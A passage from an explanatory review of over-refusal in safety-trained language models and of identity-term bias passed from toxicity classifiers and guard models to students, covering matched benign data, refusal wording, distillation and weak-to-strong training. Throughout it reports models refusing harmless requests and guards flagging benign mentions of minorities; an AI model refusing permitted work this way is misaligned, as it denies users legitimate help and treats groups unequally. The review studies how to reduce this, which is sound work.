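The matched examples reduced false refusals on all the benign sets, though not to their level before safety training. They also let more harmful requests through, as expected from the example of overlapping gradients. This increase was larger when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of written refusals. In that setting, matched examples lowered refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 98.5% to 57.1%, but successful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. All these rates come from matching refusal phrases, so an evasive reply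 to a harmful request counts as a success if it contains no apology.

The result for generic examples looks unusually bad. A student that refuses 96% of school math problems is hardly usable, and Lu and colleagues did much better with a similar mix. Their Llama 3 8B, trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, refused 41% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Xue and colleagues' student refused more than that even with matched examples. The two teams started from different versions of Llama 3, so the comparison is loose, but the advantage of matched data is probably smaller than the table suggests.

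The benign examples also have to match the trigger closely. When Xue and colleagues built them from level 2 rewordings, which drop one detail of the trigger, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%, about the same rate as with generic data.

This may explain why Lu and colleagues got disappointing results when they added XSTest's 250 safe questions to the fine-tuning data. Refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 66% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 41% for Llama 3 8B. The XSTest questions resemble harmful prompts in general, but the harmful prompts in the training data came from another dataset and did not closely match any of the XSTest questions.

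Lu and colleagues got better results from the same 250 questions by using them before the safety training. They first trained the model to move its internal representations of these questions away from those of 500 harmful prompts, then fine-tuned it on refusals in the ordinary way. In the invented example, this is like reducing the overlap from 0.8 to 0.2, so that learning to refuse the harmful question barely affects the Python one. Refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell to 15% for Llama 3 8B and 29% for Qwen2.5-7B, while the share of harmful prompts that received a safe reply fell by no more than two percentage points. The method also reduced general ability somewhat, with Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, dropping from 45% to 39%.

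FalseReject's harmless prompts also start from harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues extracted people, places, objects and concepts from the harmful prompts in existing safety datasets. One model then used these to write benign prompts that were meant to look dangerous, and a second judged whether they were actually dangerous. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model from a pool refused it and a final check found it harmless.

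FalseReject fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without another 1,300 from its own dataset. The extra examples raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that received a full or safely partial answer from 44.6% to 64.7% for Llama 3 8B, and from 53.3% to 77.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models reached about 99% on FalseReject's test prompts, but those prompts come from the same process as the training data, so OR-Bench is the better test.

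After training on FalseReject, both models handled slightly more of the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench safely than before, possibly because the FalseReject replies discuss the dangerous reading of a prompt as well as answering the safe one. In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B handled only 17% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench safely after training on general reasoning examples alone. Adding 1,300 FalseReject examples with written-out reasoning raised this to 100%. All the FalseReject prompts are benign, so the caution in the replies to them had evidently spread to harmful prompts.

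Recent methods still train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a reasoning model to run the same safety check on both kinds of prompt and reach opposite verdicts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects harmless prompts framed like attempts to bypass safety rules, samples four replies to each from the model itself, and trains on one that isn't a refusal. Its 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If every prompt were equally likely to be refused, fewer than one in a thousand would get four refusals, but 9% did. The method discards these prompts, though they are probably the ones for which the model most needs an example of a good answer.

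### The wording of the refusal

Many refusals in safety data open with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give reasons. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the two parts separately. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts, varying only the replies to the harmful prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored the fine-tuned models' replies and counted evasive or partial answers to safe questions as refusals.

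| Reply to harmful training prompts | Safe XSTest questions refused (%) | AdvBench prompts answered (%) | MaliciousInstruct prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| Stock refusal only | 52 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 29 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 45 | 2 | 2 |
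| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 56 | 2 | 4 |

Removing the stock sentence cut false refusals from 61% to 29%, with a small increase in harmful answers on one of the two sets. The other three models showed the same pattern. It also held for models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, with up to 2,048 safety examples, and when Kim and Kim shortened the reasons to one sentence, about the length of the stock refusals.

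The "Thank you" row is the most surprising because that opening contains no refusal. But it appeared only in replies to harmful prompts, so the student could learn to produce it whenever a prompt looked dangerous and then continue as it had in training. Reasons are harder to produce from a keyword alone, especially when they name the requested act. A student can learn to say "I'm sorry" in response to the word "kill", but it has to use the rest of the sentence to explain what is wrong with the request.

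Kim and Kim found some direct evidence for this. They masked each word of a prompt in turn and measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. They tested 79 safe XSTest questions. For the student trained on both stock refusals and reasons, the most influential word was a risky-sounding one 61% of the time. For the student trained only on reasons, it was a word that carried the question's real meaning in all but one case.

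The first words of a reply also affect the rest of it in models without safety training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the opening of each reply for the base model Olmo-3-7B and let it write the rest. When the opening was "I'm sorry", the model refused not only unsafe requests but also safe ones, such as a request to stop a Python process. A student that has learned to apologize too readily may therefore refuse a request even if it could have recognized it as harmless.

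Another of Kim and Kim's experiments resembles an over-cautious keyword labeler more closely than any of the other work here. They chose five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot") and trained one student for each. All the training replies gave reasons, but only the roughly 51 replies to harmful prompts containing the chosen word also began with a stock refusal. They then tested each student on 50 harmless questions per word.

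Each student was trained with stock refusals for one word, and it answered a smaller share of the harmless questions containing that word than the other four students did on average. The gap was 16.5 points for "shoot" (72% against 88.5%), 13.5 for "steal", 13 for "drug", 6.5 for "kill" and 6 for "money". The last two gaps amount to only about three questions each. The student trained purely on reasons answered 60% of the "money" questions and the student with stock refusals for "money" answered only 36%, but most of that difference also appeared in the students trained on the other words. Stock refusals can therefore strengthen a keyword's link to refusal even when they are given only to harmful prompts, though the effect is modest for some words.

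### Adding wrong labels

A weak labeler can become over-cautious when refusal spreads to harmless prompts during its own training. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that heavy supervised fine-tuning made its guard model flag harmless prompts more often, and its developers added a reinforcement learning stage to correct this. If a developer used such a guard as a labeler without the correction, the guard's false flags would become false training labels, and a student trained on them could extend refusal to other, similar harmless prompts.

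We can only infer how much the second round adds, and neither paper discussed here involves a weak safety labeler. In the closest thing to a direct test, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), models trained on deliberately planted refusals of harmless instructions also refused new harmless questions. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes a related problem in training models to admit that they don't know an answer. The training data often contained an answer for one question and "I don't know" for a very similar one, and the paper links these conflicts to unnecessary refusals.

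The gradient example suggests why wrong labels would make the spread worse. Suppose a third question, "How do I stop a Python process?", has an overlap of 0.4 with "kill a person" and 0.8 with "kill a Python process". Learning to refuse the harmful question raises the third question's refusal score by 0.4. If the labeler has also wrongly flagged "kill a Python process", a training step on that example adds another 0.8. This triples the total increase to 1.2, even though the labeler never flagged the third question. With a correct label, "kill a Python process" would have been an answered example, and training on it would have lowered the score.

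A false flag is also more likely than a correct one to make a student that extends refusals to similar prompts refuse harmless ones. The nearest neighbors of a harmful prompt include other harmful prompts, where the extra caution is useful, while those of a wrongly flagged question about Python are mostly other harmless Python questions. Such a student could exceed its labeler's false-positive rate both by refusing whole groups of prompts in which most labels are wrong, as the majority-label derivation predicts, and by extending those refusals to groups that the labeler passed.

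Wrong labels would also weaken some of the remedies. If a developer extracted triggers from a wrongly flagged prompt, there would be nothing harmful to remove, so the data would contain both a refusal and an answer to almost the same question. The first stage of Lu and colleagues' method draws prompts with the same label together and pushes harmful and harmless prompts apart, so it would move a wrongly flagged question toward the harmful ones. Replies that give specific reasons may be less vulnerable because mistakes are easier to spot. Anyone who checked an explanation of why killing a Python process is dangerous would find it absurd, whereas a stock apology reads the same whether or not the flag was right.

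## Identity terms: bias passed from toxicity classifiers to the models they train

Toxicity classifiers, which estimate how likely a text is to be rude, hateful or threatening, often mistake words such as "gay" and "Muslim" for signs of abuse. Researchers have traced this error from the classifiers to other models. Websites used such classifiers to moderate comments, and when language models turned out to produce insults, researchers used the same tools to make the models less toxic. The resulting models handled harmless text about minorities worse than other text. Most of the evidence concerns writing and classifying text, so any conclusions about chatbots that refuse requests are inferences.

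### How an identity term becomes a sign of toxicity

People who write abusive comments often name the group they are attacking. In an invented set of 100,000 comments, 8,000 (8%) are toxic. The word "gay" appears in 240 of the toxic comments and 160 of the others, so 60% of the comments containing it are toxic, and its presence multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 17. If the other words in "I am a gay man" are equally common in toxic and harmless comments, a classifier that adds up the evidence from each word will give the sentence a toxicity score of about 0.6 and flag it.

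The problem in this example can arise even if every label is correct. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, call it sampling bias and distinguish it from annotation bias, where the labels themselves are wrong, as when crowdworkers who don't know African-American English misjudge it as toxic. Checking the labels more carefully would reduce annotation bias but not sampling bias. To fix the invented dataset, a developer could add 2,600 harmless comments containing "gay", which would bring the toxic share of comments with that word down to 8%. Xue and colleagues' matched benign examples counter refusal triggers in much the same way.

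*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first papers to measure the problem. It linked false positives on identity terms to the fact that these terms appeared more often in toxic comments. In 2019, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues published more detailed measures and Civil Comments, a large set of online comments with toxicity ratings. Researchers later used this dataset to train the classifiers that helped make language models less toxic.

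### Measuring bias against a subgroup

A classifier can be accurate overall and still flag many harmless mentions of one group. One way to detect this is to compare false-positive rates between groups, as Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) do in *What's Left After Distillation?*:

false-positive-rate difference = highest group's rate − lowest group's rate

The table applies this to another invented set of 10,000 comments.

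| Comments | Toxic | Toxic and flagged | Benign | Benign and flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 400 | 360 | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| All others | 450 | 405 | 8,550 | 171 | 2% |

The classifier is 95.6% accurate and has an overall false-positive rate of only 3.8%, but its false-positive rates for the two groups differ by 28 percentage points. It catches 90% of toxic comments in both groups. The equalized odds difference, a related measure, is the larger of the gap in false-positive rates and the gap in the share of toxic comments caught. Here it is also 28 points, but that figure alone wouldn't show which kind of error was responsible.

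Some studies compare only how often a classifier flags each group of comments, without checking whether the flags are right. In the example, the classifier flags 54% of the comments that mention gay people and 6.4% of the others, a gap of 47.6 points. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap of 35 points, because 40% of the first group and 5% of the second are toxic. A gap in flag rates is therefore weak evidence of false flags unless the groups have similar shares of toxic text.

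Equal false-positive rates aren't enough either. A classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of the benign comments in both rows would have a difference of zero but be far more cautious than the one in the table. Anyone studying over-refusal needs each group's rate as well as the difference.

The majority-label derivation implies that a student trained on these labels would flag all 1,000 comments that mention gay people if it could detect only the mention. If it could also distinguish the 600 harmless comments from insults, it would flag none of those 600.

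### Detoxified language models

A classifier's bias can reach a language model in several ways. Before training the model, a developer can filter out documents the classifier scores as toxic, so that the model trains on less text about some groups. The classifier can also steer the finished model, by adjusting its word choices as it writes or by selecting among its completed texts. Or the developer can train the model to reproduce the classifier's scores. Two studies from 2021 examined filtering and steering in language models that had not been trained to refuse requests.

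Xu and colleagues tried four ways to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They trained it further on non-toxic comments, steered it with a toxicity classifier (PPLM), combined its probabilities with those of a smaller model (GeDi), or generated ten continuations and kept the one the classifier scored as least toxic. All four reduced toxicity. The researchers also measured perplexity for the first three methods; higher perplexity means the model predicts a text less well. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

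Stronger detoxification widened such gaps. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and with the strongest GeDi settings it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of unfinished tweets with the original model's, and found that the detoxified models went off topic more often if the tweet was in African-American English.

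Some of the damage probably came from training the methods on website comments and testing them on tweets, though this affected both dialects. Xu and colleagues also used Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, to remove toxic tweets from the test sets. This step probably removed some of the harmless tweets that classifiers are most likely to mislabel as toxic, so the real gap for identity mentions could be larger.

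In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They removed web documents whose Perspective score exceeded 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the training set. With the strictest filter, the model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data.

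Filtering harmed the model's predictions about some groups more than others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with a loss of 3.414 for women and 3.412 for men, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The filter therefore introduced new biases instead of only worsening existing ones.

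Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the models' output. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as very toxic were harmless in the raters' view. Identity terms were disproportionately common among these false positives. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts that came from the most strictly filtered model and scored above 0.5.

One reason for this is that a larger share of a classifier's flags are false when toxic text is rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, about 9% of the flags are false. If detoxification lowers the toxic share to 0.5%, about 69% of the flags are false, although the classifier hasn't changed. Further training to avoid flags would then mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text. A chatbot trained repeatedly against a cautious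 safety labeler may have the same problem once it has learned to refuse the plainly harmful requests.

Automatic scores can also misstate which group is worse off. With the strictest filter, Perspective flagged at least one of 25 attempts as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% in White-Aligned English. Human raters found little toxicity in either dialect, with average scores of 0.02 for African-American English and 0.04 for White-Aligned English on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated only 100 samples for each, too few to establish that toxicity was higher for White-Aligned English.

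A different weakness of loss is that it can hide a large bias. Suppose a filter on the model's output makes it 100 times less likely to produce a particular 100-token text about a female actor. The loss per token rises by only ln(100)/100, or about 0.05, which looks negligible. Welbl and colleagues prove a general version of this result and warn that a small gap in loss doesn't rule out a serious bias. Counting a chatbot's refusals of harmless requests about each group would test for bias more directly.

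### What a student learns from a teacher's scores

In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which can reveal a bias that yes-or-no labels would hide. Suppose a teacher gives "I am a tall man" a 6% chance of being toxic and "I am a gay man" a 40% chance. With a threshold of 50%, both sentences get the same non-toxic label, but a student trained to match the probabilities will learn that "gay" makes a sentence look more toxic.

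Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, explain this with a simple linear classifier. If the classifier uses m features, a student that matches the teacher's scores exactly on m + 1 independent examples must learn the teacher's weights, including any weight on an identity term. With yes-or-no labels, the student's scores only have to fall on the right side of the threshold, which many different weights can achieve. So although training on probabilities can help a student avoid rounding a 40% flag rate up or down, it can also pass on a bias too small to change any label.

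Ojha and colleagues tested whether a student model inherits its teacher's bias, using photographs of faces labeled by gender. They trained the student on data chosen to make it about equally accurate for all racial groups, and the teacher on data skewed to make it less accurate for one of them. The teacher was still more accurate than the student on average. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs raised its overall accuracy, but accuracy rose less for the group on which the teacher did badly. The student had been roughly fair and became less so without seeing any of the teacher's skewed data.

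Mohammadshahi and Ioannou got the opposite result on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts that people labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. They combined the hateful and offensive posts into one toxic class. Their teacher was BERT-Base, an older language model, and their student was the smaller DistilBERT. They divided both models' raw scores by a temperature T, as in temperature scaling, and tested several values of T. A higher T makes the probabilities less extreme. The table shows selected results, with equalized odds differences in percentage points.

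| Model | Accuracy (%) | Difference by gender | Difference by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.8 | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| Student without distillation | 73.3 | 4.79 | 6.41 |
| Distilled student, T = 1 | 73.6 | 4.35 | 6.18 |
| Distilled student, T = 5 | 74.1 | 2.97 | 3.78 |
| Distilled student, T = 9 | 73.7 | 1.28 | 2.99 |

The student became fairer at higher temperatures, and for gender it eventually became slightly fairer than the teacher. But this teacher was much fairer than the undistilled student. In the same paper's image experiments, raising the temperature generally brought the student's pattern of accuracy across classes closer to the teacher's. Both findings fit the idea that a higher temperature makes the student resemble its teacher more, in which case a biased teacher would make the student more biased. This idea alone does not explain why the student surpassed the teacher on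 gender, and in the image tests the trend toward fairness did not hold at temperatures of 20 and above. Repeating the HateXplain experiment with a deliberately biased teacher would test the idea.

The face and HateXplain results can therefore both be right, because in each case the student moved toward its teacher. *PCoreSet* (2025) gives a formal version in which the student's prediction is a weighted average of the true label and the teacher's biased prediction:

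student's prediction = λ × true label + (1 − λ) × teacher's prediction

Here λ is the weight on the true label. If a teacher gives harmless comments about gay people an average toxicity of 0.8, a student with λ = 0.5 gives them 0.4 and passes them, while a student with λ = 0.2 gives them 0.64 and flags them. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou gave the correct labels a weight of 0.2 in training, and the student in the face experiment also saw correct labels. A student trained only on a weak labeler's output has λ = 0, so nothing in its training data corrects the labeler's bias, and it would have to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

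*Reasoning About Bias*, a short 2026 workshop paper by Kumar and Jha, raises the temperature by 20% for hateful tweets to weaken the teacher's influence on them. Kumar and Jha present this as a way to keep bias from spreading, but they identify biased examples by the hate label alone. Harmless tweets that mention a minority keep the ordinary temperature, although they are the ones identity-term bias usually affects.

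Kumar and Jha report no measure by identity group, so it is unclear whether bias fell. The student was less accurate than the teacher (79.6% versus 89.8%) and missed more of the hateful tweets (25.4% versus 14.3%). To use this idea against false flags, a developer could instead reduce the teacher's influence on benign examples containing identity terms, but would need a way to find them.

Distillation also affects toxicity and stereotyping unevenly in more recent chatbots. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. With benign prompts, toxicity was 20.3% for the distilled models and 17.7% for the others, while stereotyping was 10.5% for the distilled models and 4.9% for the others. These averages don't show how much of the stereotyping was inherited from the teacher and how much arose in the student's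 own training.

The students in the two text-classification experiments were smaller than their teachers, and the face experiment used networks of equal size. A small student may have biases because of its own limited ability, and a better teacher can correct them. A strong student trained on a weak labeler's labels may instead already classify "I am a gay man" as harmless, in which case matching the labeler closely would make the student worse.

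### Fairness from weak to strong

In *Generalizing Trust*, Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this reverse position by fine-tuning strong language models on weaker models' labels and testing whether the students became more trustworthy as well as more accurate. They tried regularization, which changes training to encourage a property such as fairness, on both the weak and strong models. When they regularized both, fairness and robustness to adversarial and unfamiliar inputs improved significantly, but privacy did not improve similarly.

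This is encouraging for developers who control the labeler's training. It is less relevant to students trained on an existing guard's labels, since nobody can regularize the guard after the fact. Fairness also doesn't guarantee less over-refusal. A student could become fairer by starting to refuse harmless questions about Christians as often as it refuses those about Muslims, so a safety version of this experiment would need to report false refusals for each group.

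### Identity mentions in current filters and guards

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four filters for pretraining data and three guard models in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Two filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary (the Shutterstock list), and the other two are classifiers. The guard models are Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, each with about 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran all seven on English sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers often use for pretraining.

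The table shows how often four of the systems flagged sentences mentioning different groups, as percentages.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |

All three guards flagged mentions of transgender people more often than those of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than those of men. The guards come from different organizations and follow different policies, so one organization's policy can't explain the pattern. The slur list was an exception, flagging 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones, because it doesn't contain slurs aimed at transgender people.

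These rates come only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are much higher than the guards' rates on ordinary text. On 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard classified about 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe. The audit also compares flag rates, not false-positive rates, so some of the gap could come from real differences in what the sentences contain.

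Sexual content is a likely source of such differences. About 77% of the transgender mentions in the sample contained a term from the sexual word list, compared with about 49% of the cisgender ones, and the guards' flags tended to match this list more than the other filters. In the most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a term from the sexual word list, so the guard may have flagged them mainly for sexual language. Comparing sentences that differ only in the group they mention would help separate the effect of the group from that of sexual language.

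Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics undergraduates to decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guards flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes an African-American drag queen as a fictional character probably inspired by the activist Sylvia Rivera.

The 91.3% figure doesn't estimate how often guards are wrong in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed and at least one had to be wrong. The annotators also weighed the disadvantages of removing a text against those of keeping it, which is a different question from whether the text is harmful. They might have kept a hateful political argument because models should learn that such views exist. A guard that flags it may be following its own policy correctly.

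The two annotators gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both usually chose to keep the sentence, which made chance agreement likely. If each had kept 83% of the sentences at random, they would have agreed about 72% of the time. The paper also acknowledges that two people from one university program can't represent the range of views on sexual or political content.

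Still, the audit suggests that the same bias could affect a student twice. If a developer filters pretraining text with a biased classifier, the student sees fewer harmless sentences about transgender people. If a guard with a similar bias then labels its safety data, the student has less knowledge to help it correct the false flags. Nobody seems to have measured this combined effect. It would matter because strong students are expected to correct weak labels largely by using what they learned in pretraining.

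### Reclaimed slurs

Some mentions of identity are harder to judge because the same word can be an insult or a sign of affection. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with pride or as a joke. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether current systems recognize reclaimed use. Their audit uses 300 social media posts, 100 each for a slur against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had reviewed each post, and about 59% counted as reclaimed use.

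The researchers tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose models and Perspective API. Their agreement with the communities' majority judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall, where 0 is chance. Agreement was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the one against Black people, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. Moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. WildGuard did worst, flagging every reclaimed post as harmful.

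These results need careful interpretation because the systems weren't all given the same task. WildGuard is designed to judge requests to a chatbot, and a social media post isn't a request. Chance and Chang also had to convert the guards' verdicts into "reclaimed" or "derogatory", so when a guard flagged a post for some other reason, it still counted as labeling the slur derogatory. The human reviewers were told to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the general-purpose models didn't include this instruction. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing context.

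A second prompt included the assumption about the author and definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. ShieldGemma judges text against a written policy, to which the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed. Its F1 score for recognizing reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the improvement therefore resembles the effect of raising a flagging threshold, which also lets more real abuse through.

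A strong student might recognize reclaimed slurs better than its labeler does, but it can't infer who wrote a post if the text contains no clues. The labels may also not train it to use such clues when they exist. If WildGuard labeled these 300 posts as training data, it would label every reclaimed use harmful, so the student would have no correctly labeled example of the exception.

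## Confidence in the student's own predictions and the assumed share of harmful prompts

A strong student may know from pretraining that people also use slurs with affection, but ordinary training on WildGuard's labels doesn't encourage it to rely on that knowledge. Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to their training that does encourage this, by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak label. To use this term on safety data, a developer has to assume what share of the prompts is harmful, and an over-cautious labeler gives a poor estimate of that share.

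### How the confidence loss works

For each prompt, the loss is:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful, and h is that estimate rounded to 0 or 1. The weak label is w, which in the original experiments was the labeler's probability rather than a yes-or-no verdict. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is smallest when f equals its target. The first term pulls f toward w. The second pulls f toward h, which reinforces the student's current prediction.

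The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Burns and colleagues raised it steadily from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so the student at first learned only from the weak labels. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

A prediction rounds to 1 if f is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half of the examples scored above it, instead of fixing it at 0.5. In a batch of 32, the 16 examples with the highest scores became 1 and the other 16 became 0, whatever the scores were.

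The two terms combine into a single cross-entropy loss with the target (1 − α) × w + α × h. The table shows this target for a benign prompt with a yes-or-no weak label.

| Labeler's verdict | Student's side of the threshold | Target at α = 0.5 | Target at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Benign | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Flagged | Harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Passed | Benign | 0 | 0 |
| Passed | Harmful | 0.50 | 0.75 |

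The loss is meant for the case in the top row, where the student disagrees with a false flag and the flag then has much less influence on training. The same mechanism backfires in the bottom row, where the labeler correctly passed the prompt but the loss at α = 0.75 trains the student to flag it.

### Results on the original tasks

With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students perform slightly worse. On some datasets it had little effect or made results worse, for instance when the labeler and student were close in size, or when larger models did worse even with correct labels.

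The students agreed with their labelers less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases the student matched the correct answers more closely than the labels it had been trained on. The loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training at the best moment would have added only about 5 percentage points to PGR with the loss, compared with 15 without it.

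The confidence loss helped much less when the labeler's errors were trivial to copy. In the experiment that wrote the weak label into each prompt, the average PGR with the loss was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Results varied widely between tasks, and a few improved noticeably, but the low average is discouraging for keyword-triggered flags, which are also easy to copy.

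The loss was designed for classifiers. Burns and colleagues considered the threshold rule practical only when there are few possible answers, and a chatbot's written reply has no single score to compare with a threshold. A developer could instead train a harm classifier with the loss and use it to decide which prompts to refuse.

Burns and colleagues also tried a variant that needs no threshold and might suit text generation. It multiplies the labeler's probability by the student's for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the labeler gives a harmless prompt a 60% chance of being harmful and the student gives it 20%, the training target is 27%. If the labeler instead gives it 90%, the target is 69%, which still favors the wrong answer. The variant beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss. It also seems poorly suited to a labeler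 as overconfident as the Llama model in Hu's comparison.

### Why the assumed share matters

A threshold that splits each batch in half assumes that half of the examples belong to each class. This assumed share, called the class prior, was about right for the 2023 language tasks, because Burns and colleagues had removed examples from the larger class whenever it made up more than 55% of a dataset. Harmful prompts are usually a minority, so a prior of one half is usually too high for them.

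In the running example, 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts are harmful. The table shows the fewest mistakes a student can make under different priors, even if it ranks every harmful prompt above every benign one.

| Assumed harmful share | Prompts above the threshold | Benign prompts above it | Harmful prompts below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 24.7% (labeler's flag rate) | 2,470 | 470 | 0 |
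| 20% (true share) | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The set contains only 1,000 borderline prompts, so with a prior of 50%, at least 2,000 of the misplaced prompts are everyday questions. The labeler passed nearly all of them, and the student would have too. At α = 0.75, the loss trains the student to refuse them anyway, which could make it far more cautious than its labeler.

When the classes are not evenly split, Burns and colleagues recommend calculating the prior from the weak model's predictions. This works if the labeler's false flags and missed harms are roughly equal in number. An over-cautious labeler makes the estimated harmful share too high, and in the example at least 470 benign prompts end up above the threshold.

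The student may refuse more than 470 of the 1,000 borderline prompts. If it can't tell them apart, a different 47% may land above the threshold each time it sees them. At α = 0.5, their average target is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.535, so a student with a cut-off of 0.5 refuses all 1,000. If the prior is instead the true share, which is less than five percentage points away, the average target is 0.3 and the student refuses none.

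Balancing the data doesn't avoid the problem if the labeler's flags determine the balance. Suppose a developer discards passed prompts at random until 2,470 flagged and 2,470 passed ones remain. Only about 1,870 of these 4,940 prompts are harmful, so a threshold that flags half of them still flags at least 600 benign prompts.

Small batches cause further errors even when the assumed share is right. If 20% of prompts are harmful, a batch of 32 contains six or seven on average, but about one batch in five contains four or fewer. In those batches, placing the top six prompts above the threshold puts at least two benign prompts there. EleutherAI, which processed one example at a time, set its threshold at the median of the 32 most recent predictions. A developer with unbalanced data could instead use the last thousand or more predictions and set the threshold so that the assumed share of them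 falls above it.

### Estimating the share without trusting the labeler

The most direct way to estimate the share of harmful prompts is to have experts judge a random sample of the training prompts. With 400 prompts and a true share of 20%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The sample must come from the student's training data because developers often add extra harmful prompts to it, so real traffic would give too low a figure.

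A developer can get a better estimate from the same amount of work by sampling flagged and passed prompts separately. The labeler's verdicts then only sort the prompts into two groups, and the experts decide what each group contains. Suppose they check 200 prompts from each group in the running example and find 146 harmful ones among the flagged prompts and 5 among the passed ones. The estimated share is:

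0.247 × 146/200 + 0.753 × 5/200 ≈ 0.199

The margin of error falls to about 2.3 points. This method works even when the labeler is very cautious, because the experts' verdicts correct its flag rate.

If the labeler's error rates are already known, the developer can correct the flag rate without a new sample. Let r be the flag rate, s the share of harmful prompts that the labeler flags, and a its false-positive rate. Then:

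harmful share = (r − a) / (s − a)

In the example, this is (0.247 − 0.084) / (0.9 − 0.084), or 20%. But the false-positive rate has to be measured on a similar mix of prompts. If it were measured only on everyday questions, where it is 1%, the estimate would rise to 27%. Using the 60% rate from borderline prompts alone would give a negative share, which is obviously wrong.

Although the student is the more capable model, averaging its scores does not give an independent estimate of the share of harmful prompts, because training on weak labels pulls that average toward the labeler's flag rate. In the majority-label derivation, the student's scores average 24.7%, exactly the labeler's rate.

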